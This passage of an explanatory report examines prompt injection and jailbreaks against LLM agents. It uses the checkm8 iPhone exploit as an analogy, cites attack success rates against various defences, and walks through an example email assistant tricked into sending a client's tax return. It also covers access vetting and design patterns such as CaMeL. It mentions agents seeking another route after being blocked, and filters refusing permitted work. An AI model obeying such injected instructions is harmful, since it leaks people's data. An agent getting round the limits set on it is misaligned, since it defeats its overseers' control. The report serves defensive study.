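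Nasr and colleagues instead let the attacker see the result of each attempt and adjust the next one. They had four ways of doing this, and for each defence they chose whichever seemed most likely to work:

- calculating from the model's internals which changes to the text would help
- training an attacking model by trial and error
- having a model produce variations on an attack and keeping the best
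- running an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences

Most of the defences let through over 90% of attacks. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, let through 96%, compared with 2% of the attacks in a fixed benchmark. PIGuard, a detector that screens text for injections, did better than the other detectors but still failed 71% of the time. Another defence repeated the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task. An attack got past it by presenting the malicious steps as ones the model had to finish before it could do what the user wanted.

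These attackers had large computing budgets, and their automated search against the detectors had access to each detector's confidence score. A stranger on the internet might lack these advantages. But the people in the competition had less information and did better. On a selected subset of scenarios, they collectively succeeded in every scenario, while automated search succeeded in 69%. The research team also included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose employers had little to gain from exaggerating the problem.

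Despite this result, some training methods and detectors are worth having as one layer among several. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that these stop most attacks by people who do not adapt to the defense.

Jailbreaks show the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests of 15 closed models from five companies by Cisco, which sells security products. Cisco compared single prompts with conversations in which the attacker rephrased a refused request or built up to it gradually. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that single prompts succeeded 2.7% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 3.6% against Claude Opus 4.6, while the longer attacks succeeded 24.7% and 16.2% of the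 time. Against three Amazon models, single prompts succeeded more often than the longer attacks. Turning on reasoning mode in one version of xAI's Grok cut the success rate of the longer attacks from 88.3% to 43.5%. A model's score on single prompts is therefore a poor guide to how well it will resist a persistent attacker, or even to how well the same model will do with a different setting.

### Falling attack rates in 2026

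Developers have made progress since then. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which attackers succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with a hundred. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a later Gray Swan test in which attackers had 15 attempts and succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5.

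The improvement in web browsing looks larger still. VentureBeat reported that attackers hijacked Opus 4.8's browser agent 31% of the time without safeguards. The Decoder gives 3.7% for Opus 5, also without safeguards, although the two figures may count successes differently. With Anthropic's safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios. One safeguard scans incoming text for hidden instructions, and another blocks dangerous actions. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported results at least as good as Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it included.

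Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes GPT-Red, an OpenAI model trained to find prompt injections while other models are trained to resist them. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1. OpenAI now trains its products on GPT-Red's attacks, which has made its models more resistant. One attack, Fake Chain-of-Thought, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but succeeds less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

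That last figure measures a model against the attacker that helped to train it. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when a model faces a new attacker. The team, at Google DeepMind, noted that fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from a public Gray Swan competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They built a harder test to find out whether developers had solved the problem.

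The test has 100 scenarios in which a model works through a task using software tools, and an attacker hides text in the result of the last tool call. The attack succeeds if the model then makes a particular call that has nothing to do with its task, such as recording someone's vital signs after booking a tutoring session. The team ran 16 AI agents in eight groups to find wording that worked. The agents shared notes and could see each other's best attempts. Each scenario got up to 320 attempts.

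Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model, resisted attack in 66 of the 100 scenarios, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 10. Three leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, each resisted attack in one scenario.

Stronger attackers succeeded more often against the same model. When weaker Gemini models attacked Gemini 4 Argon, it resisted the first 150 attempts in every scenario. When a copy of Gemini 4 Argon attacked it, it did so in 87% of scenarios. An unchanged model can therefore become less secure as attackers get better tools, much as the A12 iPhone did when Paradigm Shift published usbliter8.

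The test was harsher than ordinary use because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model and chose harmless goals, which made the attacks harder for the models to recognise. In a smaller experiment on the older Gemini 3.6 Flash, with malicious goals and those defences switched on, their method still succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios, within 25 attempts each. They did not test any Claude or GPT model, so their results do not show how Opus 5 would have done.

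More training does not always help, either. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and suggests that a large collection may consist of one attack repeated many times. A newer model also does not improve in every respect. Opus 5.5 did well on prompt injection, but when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the usual safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

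### Deciding whether to plan around a flaw

A developer can retrain a hosted model, as OpenAI did with Atlas, or stop offering it, and neither is possible with a bootrom. The developer can also leave the model unchanged and improve the filters around it. In Anthropic's browser tests, 13.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 without safeguards, 10.7% with the original safeguards and 2.0% with improved ones. Apple similarly changed the Enclave's software for the iPhone X and left the bootrom as it was.

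Open-weight models are more like the iPhone, because a developer cannot change the copies people have already downloaded. How much this matters depends on the attack. A company that runs an open-weight model and fears prompt injection will want to install a better version when one appears, but someone who wants a model to answer dangerous questions will keep the old one.

A defender of a hosted model can reasonably treat a particular trick as repairable and the general susceptibility to jailbreaks and prompt injection as permanent. Parameterised queries remove the cause of SQL injection, so a programmer can explain why the next attack will also fail. Retraining a model only lowers the success rate of the attackers that the developer has tested against. It can nearly eliminate a single trick such as Fake Chain-of-Thought, but nobody has explained why a model that resists known tricks should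 resist the next one, and Kurakin and colleagues found new ones when they looked.

A company also risks more by trusting a repair that fails than by building limits around a flaw that later disappears. The limits cost money and make the product less convenient, but a failed repair exposes everything the model can reach.

### What else the attacker needs

The same model can be much easier to exploit in one setting than in another. VentureBeat reported on tests of Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic published in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts at prompt injection failed, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking, attackers had a 78.6% success rate by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. The weights were the same, so the difference came from the settings and from what the model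 was reading and doing.

The CERT/CC entry on checkm8 listed things an attacker needed besides the bug, such as the phone itself. A defender can make a similar list for a model. The list has four preconditions, though not every attack needs all of them.

An attacker has to get hostile input to the model, either by typing it in or by leaving it somewhere the model will read it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists websites, emails, documents and databases as sources of untrusted text that can enter the same context as a system's instructions. Anyone with a copy of the weights can supply any input without having to get past a provider's filters.

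The model has to hold secrets or authority that the attacker wants. Secrets include anything in the text the model is working from, even if it has been instructed not to reveal it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with an automated attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all revealed every secret they held, the first two within ten rounds. Only one of nine defence configurations withstood the attacks, with no leaks in 15,000 attempts. It used ordinary program code to check each response before the user received it. Authority means permission to act in someone else's name, such as by approving a payment. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a long-standing term for a program that an attacker can trick into using privileges the attacker lacks.

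The attacker needs a channel through which the model can act or leak information. Tools for sending mail and running code are obvious examples, but a tool that seems only to bring information in can also send it out. Syed and colleagues give the example of an agent that includes personal data in a query to an outside search service.

Finally, an attacker who wants continuing control, rather than a single document, needs the effect to outlast the session. Syed and colleagues warn that an agent's memory can carry compromised information from one session to the next.

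### Comparing the preconditions with checkm8's limits

For each precondition, the table lists the limit that hindered someone using checkm8 and the nearest equivalent for a model.

| Precondition | Limit on checkm8 | Equivalent for a model | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile input reaches the model | The attacker needs a cable and a device in DFU mode | Control over who can supply input or obtain the weights | Ordinary text from anywhere can carry an attack |
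| The model holds secrets or authority | The Secure Enclave guards the keys and limits guesses | Secrets and approvals that stay outside the model | The model has to read some private data to be useful |
| It has a channel to act or leak | None, because the attacker already has the device | Control over tools, recipients and network connections | A harmful answer needs no tool |
| The effect outlasts the session | A restart clears the attacker's code | Loss of the model's state between sessions | Memory, files and the hostile text itself may remain |

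Of the things a checkm8 attacker needs, the USB cable has the weakest equivalent for AI models. The attacker has to plug a cable into the iPhone, but someone attacking a model can send it text from anywhere and try again if the first message fails. A developer who wants a similar barrier has to create one, for example by admitting only vetted users.

Some attacks need much less than the full list. A user who wants dangerous information that the model learned in training needs only a prompt that gets the model to answer, because the harm comes from the answer itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 judges that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Removing the model's tools and memory would not change that. The remaining defenses are controlling who can use the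 model and filtering their prompts and its answers.

Holding secrets and approvals outside the model is the closest match to Apple's design, but the blackbird exploit shows how this can fail. The Enclave checked addresses that the hostile processor had supplied, but misread them. A person who approves an agent's actions based on the agent's own summary takes a similar risk. People also tire of approving actions, which Syed and colleagues list among the problems of systems that keep a human in the loop.

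Unlike a bootrom, a capable agent may act on its own initiative to get past a limit that keeps it from finishing its task, even when no outside attacker is involved. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's documentation, the model's behaviour is not a security control, and warns that an agent may try another route after being blocked. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes this happening outside the laboratory too. A limit on an agent therefore has to hold against the agent itself as well as anyone sending it messages.

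A model's defender has one advantage over Apple. A thief with an iPhone can copy whatever he decrypts over the cable, so Apple could not protect the data by blocking its transfer. Someone who attacks a model by email is somewhere else and has to get the data sent to him, so a defender who controls where the model can send things may be able to stop that even after the injection has worked.

### An email assistant

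Suppose an accountant sets up an assistant, built on a hosted model, to handle her email. It starts whenever a message arrives, and reads the message and any attachments, whoever sent them. It can search all her files, including her clients' tax returns. It writes replies and sends them from her address to any recipient without asking her. It also keeps notes on her clients and her preferences, which it reads at the start of each session.

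This is a useful design and a risky one. OpenAI advises Atlas users against instructions as broad as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", which is roughly what the accountant has asked for. Her assistant meets every precondition on the list:

- Anyone who knows her address can put text in front of the model. The attacker needs no account or special equipment, and can try as many different wordings as he likes.
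- The model can read her mail and her clients' records, and it can write in her name. Many websites reset passwords by email, so her mailbox also gives some authority over her other accounts.
- The assistant can send whatever it finds to any address. The attacker does not even need an unusual channel, because replying to people who write in is the assistant's job.
- The assistant may copy a hostile instruction into its notes. Even if it keeps no notes, the message stays in the mailbox, where a later search can bring it up again, rather as a doctored charger can attack a T2 Mac again each time the chip restarts.

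An attack might begin with a message from someone who says he is looking for an accountant and asks about fees. Further down, he falsely claims that office procedure requires the assistant to attach a certain client's latest tax return before it can answer. If the model follows this instruction, it searches the files, attaches the return and sends a polite reply about fees. The accountant may not find out unless she reads her sent mail.

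The design also exposes the model to jailbreaks. The accountant is supposed to be its only user, but the assistant answers strangers, so any of them can ask it questions unrelated to tax.

David C gives a simple way to estimate the worst case by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the model's tools. Here the attacker could reach everything in the mailbox and the files, and do anything a person could do by writing as the accountant. She could state that as a bound on the harm, but it would be too high to reassure her or her clients.

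The accountant cannot lower the risk much by keeping strangers' messages away from the model, because answering them is a large part of what she wants it to do. She can do more about the other preconditions. David C relays a suggestion from a public discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A prospective client may write to the accountant but has no right to search her files, so under that rule the assistant could not search them either while handling his message.

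## Narrowing who can reach the model

The company that develops a model can choose who uses it, even though the accountant cannot control who emails her. Restricting access in this way is the closest equivalent to checkm8's requirement that an attacker physically have the phone. Someone who wants to misuse a hosted model needs either an account that can send it prompts or a copy of its weights.

Restricting access to a model is in some ways a weaker barrier than the cable that checkm8 requires. A phone is in one place at a time, while several people can share an account from anywhere, and anyone who obtains the model file can copy it. A developer can also let in more people at any time, and often earns money by doing so, but it can shut people out within hours.

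### Five degrees of access

A developer has roughly five choices, listed here from the tightest to the loosest.

| Who can use the model | Enforcer | Cost to legitimate users | How the limit fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the developer | The developer's own security and staff | Everyone else goes without | Someone steals the weights, or an employee misuses the model |
| Named partners | Contracts and the partners' login systems | Organisations outside the list have to wait | A partner or contractor lets someone else in |
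| Verified users | Identity checks, login keys and reviewers | Paperwork, delay and loss of anonymity | An approved user has bad intentions, or loses control of the account |
| Anyone, through filters | The model's refusals and separate filtering systems | The filters block some harmless requests | A user finds a jailbreak |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | None | None | There is no limit left to fail |

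OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, which kept the public from jailbreaking it. But an unreleased model still runs inside the company that made it, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that a model with advanced hacking skills could also cause harm through its own unauthorised actions, during development as well as after release.

### Named partners

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company did not put it on general sale but gave access to members of Project Glasswing, a consortium meant to repair existing code before attackers had similar tools. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the members. The consortium had about 50 members at first, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*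 (2026).

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group, communicating through a private Discord channel, guessed the model's web address and gained access on the day Anthropic announced the project. Fortune (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, adds that one member was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one. The group based its guess on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up involved in AI training.

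According to the same report, the group had not used the model for cyberattacks but still had access when the story came out. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and said it had found no effect on its own core systems.

On this account, the group needed one insider's access and a good guess to reach the model, and did not have to jailbreak it or steal its weights. Each partner and supplier adds people who might share access or lose control of it, and a consortium of 50 large organisations includes many such people. Because the group did not obtain the weights, Anthropic could still cut it off by closing the route it had used.

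Partner-only access has drawbacks for everyone else. Anthropic's contracts at first restricted what partners could tell others about the flaws they found. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that the company later loosened those terms. Until then, a company outside the programme could have been running software with a serious flaw that a partner knew about but was not free to discuss.

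### Verified users

A list of named partners becomes impractical when thousands of security teams want access. Developers then need an application process, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have built one.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but at first limit its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. According to Fortune (2026), these included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme. OpenAI declined to name the organisations, so outsiders cannot judge how carefully it chose them.

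Under that programme, Daybreak, OpenAI's models refuse approved users less often. The Blue tier covers defensive work such as analysing malware. The Red tier adds more aggressive work, such as penetration testing, in which a team attacks a system with its owner's permission. In September OpenAI expected to open Astra's advanced functions to Blue users next, but at the end of November its terms still gave them only the standard version unless their organisation also had Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra always required Red approval. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, required a separate approval in addition to Red.

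Individuals can apply only for Blue. They need a paid plan, an identity check and a hardware security key, a small device that proves at login that its owner is present. According to Biometric Update, the identity check connects a real person to the account, and the key protects the account afterwards. The key gives some of the protection that the need for a cable gave iPhone owners, because a thief on another continent may fool the user but still lacks the device. Neither control shows what an approved person intends to do.

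Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers of access. An individual can apply for Defense Access with a government photo ID and, if asked, a live selfie. Red Team Access, which covers writing exploits, is open only to organisations, with up to 75 users each. Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and allows up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews applicants for this tier with the US government.

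Software enforces some of these terms. On Anthropic's developer platform, for example, an organisation that exceeds its user limit loses the extra access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. Other terms depend on the applicant's word. Organisations applying for the two higher tiers attest that they carry out background checks and control the devices their staff use. These attestations are a weaker safeguard than software, because Anthropic may not learn that one was false until something goes wrong.

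These checks take honest users' time and reduce their privacy. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand was slowing the Red Team reviews. A small testing firm without recognised credentials needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers. axi0mX, who published checkm8 under a pseudonym, would have to give his real name, and as an individual he could not apply for the tier that covers writing exploits. In an October version of its terms, Anthropic said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. This seems to describe some of the firms that sell phone-unlocking tools.

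Anthropic warns that its filters may still block permitted work by approved users. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models.

### The public, through filters

Anthropic initially judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release of a model like Mythos Preview. Less than three months later, it released such a model to the public, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners.

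Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic. Fable has classifiers, separate AI systems that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using one model's answers to train another). When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic removes the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos.

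A developer can decide which subjects each person may use a model for, as well as who may use it. For example, Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version of a model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones still in place.

These filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but Anthropic sent most requests about biology and chemistry to the older model, so a biochemist would encounter the filters far more often than a novelist would.

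Testers spent over 1,000 hours in an external bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely. It wants the remaining jailbreaks to take enough time and resources that it can catch people using them, so it keeps records of all traffic to these models for 30 days.

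OpenAI takes a similar approach with the public version of Astra. In OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the model alone let through about one request in twelve, OpenAI also relies on classifiers and on investigating abuse afterwards. It applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so the model's behaviour varies among public users.

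### Withdrawing access

Three days after Fable's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern, and the company disabled both models for all customers to be sure it complied. Willison (2026) was running a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute, and the last reply came just before 10 that evening.

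Nobody could have recalled a phone exploit or a downloaded model that quickly. But the order also required Anthropic to distinguish users by nationality, which it evidently could not do in time. A developer can sort its users only by facts it has checked. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide to the order from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls for establishing users' nationality.

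Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak. It described the method as asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down. The government's letter gave no details, so outsiders had little to compare with Anthropic's version.

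The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models began to return the next day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier to block the reported technique.

### Which flaws access limits cover

Vetting works best against jailbreaks by users, because fewer people get to try, the developer knows who they are, and someone who makes hundreds of suspicious attempts risks losing their account.

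Vetting users does little against prompt injection, because the attacker only has to leave text where the model will read it. Even if the accountant showed her passport and logged in with a hardware key, the attacker's email asking for a client's tax return would still reach the model.

Vetted users may even be at greater risk. Suppose a bank with Red Team Access asks its model to examine an open-source program, and a stranger has hidden instructions in the program's comments. The stranger's instructions then reach a model that refuses less than the public version does, even though only the bank passed the checks for access.

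A developer can also sell a model's work without letting customers prompt the model freely. In August, Anthropic made Mythos 5 available through Claude Security, its product for examining code (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* reports that users receive only certain results, such as a description of a flaw or a proposed repair, and that the system rejects requests to carry out an attack. Anthropic's terms also let approved firms use the model to examine customers' code and deliver a finished report, provided the customers never send the model a prompt or see its raw output. Customers who cannot prompt the model have few chances to jailbreak it, but their code still goes into it, including any instructions an outsider has written there.

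### How an access limit ends

Limits on who can use a model permanently stop working once its weights leak. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't suspend their account, apply filters outside the model or record what they ask. They can also retrain the model to refuse less.

Publishing a model's weights benefits legitimate users, but nobody can recall the copies afterwards. With the weights, users can keep their data on their own computers, study the model closely, and keep working even if a government orders the developer to switch the model off.

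Theft has the same effect on a smaller scale, at least at first, because a thief needs expensive hardware to run a large model and may prefer to keep it secret. But if the theft stays secret, defenders will keep relying on a limit that no longer exists. Filters don't help here either, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so anyone who copied Fable's weights would also have Mythos.

An access limit also loses its value when other people build a model with the same abilities. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the leading ones. The gap may be longer or shorter for a particular skill, such as hacking. If the gap were also four months for Astra, which OpenAI designated Critical on 1 September 2026, an open model with similar abilities would appear around the start of 2027.

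A developer's own public models can catch up with its restricted one sooner. On a cybersecurity test called CyScenarioBench, the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Opus 5.5, a model on general sale, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. Within the same autumn, the public could use a model with at least as much hacking ability as the restricted one, so only safeguards, rather than limits on access, kept users from that ability.

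### Whether a delay is worth having

A delay of a few months can do lasting good if defenders use it to repair flaws, because those flaws stay repaired after attackers get a comparable model. By June 2026 the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws with Mythos Preview. Anthropic also used the time to develop the classifiers it needed before releasing Fable.

Finding a flaw is only the first step in repairing it, though. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports that a project to help maintainers of open-source software had identified 858 issues and produced 263 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 143. Some of the issues may not have needed a patch, but much of the work clearly remained after the model's contribution. Delaying wider access to the model does not help protect products that nobody can update, such as phones with the checkm8 flaw.

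Defenders outside the programme also gain little unless someone else fixes the software they use. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. That should widen the benefit, although each additional user might misuse the access or lose control of it.

One argument that restricted release gives false assurance is that the restrictions can loosen quickly. In April about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview. By late 2026 an individual with an ordinary paid plan could apply to use a newer Mythos model for defensive work and hope for an answer in two days. Anthropic kept tighter controls on the most dangerous uses, but restricted access now covered a much larger group. OpenAI regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune, so it has a financial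 reason to admit more users when it decides who gets access.

The reported breach of Mythos Preview supports the same argument. For about two weeks, Anthropic's list of partners did not include everyone who had access to the model.

The argument for delay is stronger when defenders use the time to prepare. A hospital that hears of a restricted hacking model should assume that criminals will have something similar within months and start updating its systems. If it waits because access is restricted, the delay leaves it no safer. Unlike checkm8's cable requirement, an access limit is temporary, so a developer that offers one as part of a bound on harm has to say when it expects the limit to expire.

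## Narrowing tools and the flow of data

Vetting users does not keep out hostile email, so the accountant has to assume that some message will eventually deceive her assistant. She can still limit what a deceived assistant can do, much as the Secure Enclave limits a hijacked iPhone processor.

Ordinary programs outside the model limit which tools it can call, what data it receives and where its output goes. Clever wording has no effect on these programs, because they compare values and never follow instructions contained in text.

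### Three things to keep apart

The simplest rule, from Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), is to avoid giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside all at once. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, fetch the data and send it out, but the theft fails if any one of the three is missing.

An agent can leak data just by loading an image from the web, because the image's address can contain whatever the agent has just read. A link that the user clicks can leak data the same way. Willison also describes a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site, that had all three properties by itself. It could open private code, read public bug reports that anyone can file, and publish proposed changes.

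He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The companies fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data left, without changing the model. The problem kept returning in new products. In *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison relays a later demonstration against Antigravity, Google's programming tool. A web page with instructions in one-pixel type got the tool to collect passwords and code from the user's workspace and send them out through its browser.

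Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

Meta's version covers more kinds of harm. Willison's rule is about stolen data, so it does not apply to an agent that reads strangers' messages and can delete records but cannot send data out. Meta's rule applies to that agent because the agent can access a sensitive system and change it by deleting records.

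Meta's version is also more permissive in two ways. It allows all three properties if a person or some other reliable check approves the agent's actions, whereas Willison tells users to avoid the combination entirely. It also lets an agent change its properties partway through a session. An agent might research a topic on the open web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Hostile text from the web may still be in its context, but the agent can no longer send anything out.

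Counting properties is a crude test. An assistant that reads strangers' email and can send mail passes if it sees no private data, but someone could still trick it into sending fraudulent messages from the accountant's address. Meta says its rule does not cover every threat and should supplement the older principle of giving a program only the privileges it needs.

### Six ways to build an agent

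A designer who needs all three properties in one product can divide the work so that no single model has all of them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this. All six share the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker can still do | Tasks it allows |
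|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Get a wrong action from the list, if he can influence the request | Routine customer service |
| Plan then execute | Untrusted data cannot add or change steps | Alter the content of a planned step, such as an email's text | Tasks whose steps are clear from the start |
| Map-reduce | Each document goes to a separate model, which can return only a restricted answer | Get his own document misjudged | Sorting invoices, CVs or reviews |
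| Dual LLM | The model with tools never reads untrusted text | Corrupt the text that a second model, without tools, extracts or writes | Drafting replies, finding details in messages |
| Code then execute | The same, with the whole plan written as a program | Corrupt the data that the program handles | Longer tasks that a program can express |
| Context minimisation | The user's prompt is gone by the time the model writes its answer | Distort the search that the prompt produced | Looking things up for untrusted users |

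Suppose a user tells an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. Under plan-then-execute, the model commits to two steps before it reads any data. It will read today's calendar, then email the boss. An instruction that an attacker has hidden in a calendar invitation cannot add a third step or change the recipient, because the plan already fixes both, but it can still change the text of the email.

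A fixed plan protects less when its steps are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that tidies a user's files and commits to only two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. A hostile file could still cause the assistant to find confidential documents and move them to a public network drive. The plan's steps stay the same, but the attacker chooses what the commands act on.

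Map-reduce avoids that problem by restricting what the model can answer. To collect a month's invoices, a program gives each file to a separate model that may answer only yes or no. A malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but its author could have achieved the same thing by sending a fake invoice. The file cannot affect any other file or change where the invoices go.

The stricter patterns remove more capabilities. A model that can only answer yes or no cannot report that an invoice looks unusual. For a programming assistant, the safest design in the paper turns outside documentation into a rigid list of functions, with names limited to perhaps 30 characters. The assistant never receives the explanations and examples that programmers read documentation for.

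Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support these patterns by reasoning about ten example applications, without measuring attack rates. This approach suits claims about a system's structure, since no attack tests are needed to show that a model without a tool for sending mail cannot send any. But the reasoning assumes that programmers build each barrier correctly. The team also expects most products to need several patterns together.

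### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, the best-known complete system of this kind. It combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns and also labels the data. Suppose the accountant asks CaMeL to email her client Dana the meeting time Dana proposed in her last message.

1. A planning model reads the accountant's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that finds Dana's last message, extracts the proposed time and emails a confirmation to Dana.
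2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the message and returns the time. The planning model never sees the message or the answer. It refers to the time only by a name, much as a programmer writes "x" for a number he does not know yet.
3. CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, the software that carries out each line. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it, so the time carries a label showing that it came from Dana's email.
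4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy. The policy might allow the email only if its recipient may read everything in it. If the values do not meet the policy, the call does not go ahead.

If Dana's message contained an instruction to forward all tax returns, that instruction would reach only the second model, which cannot search files or send mail. That model could at most return a false time. When a program handles private and untrusted data together, the interpreter can use the labels to stop a tax return from going to someone who is not allowed to read it, even if the plan allows the email.

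Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and other colleagues published in 2024. It gives an agent software tools in four simulated settings: a bank, the messaging service Slack, a travel service and an office. Each test gives the agent an ordinary task and puts an attacker's instruction in something the agent will read. AgentDojo then checks the state of the simulated bank or mailbox to determine whether the agent completed its task and whether the attacker succeeded. Running the same tasks without attacks shows how much a defence reduces the agent's usefulness.

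Two teams tested CaMeL on AgentDojo while evaluating their own competing systems. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) averaged results over six styles of attack. *APEX* (2026) used a different model.

| Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with CaMeL | Attack-free tasks completed, without and with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 43.1% |
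| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% → 0% | 59.8% → 37.1% |
| *APEX* | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 17.0% → 1.1% | 88.7% → 76.3% |

CaMeL stopped almost every attack in these tests, but reduced task completion by between 12 and 23 percentage points. It was also slow, mainly because the model had to write and revise programs. On 200 AgentDojo cases, Li and colleagues measured an average of 81.7 seconds with CaMeL and 6.3 without it. Both teams had a reason to make a rival look worse, and a different setup might lose fewer tasks. The large gap between their results suggests that the reduction depends a good deal on the model and the implementation.

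CaMeL did less well on other benchmarks. On MCPTox, where attackers hide instructions in tool descriptions, Li and colleagues found that 12.3% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL with Qwen3-max. A planner that never reads email still has to read the tool descriptions, so isolating the email does not protect against instructions hidden there. On AgentLAB, which spreads an attack over many steps and records, the attack success rate was 35.2%.

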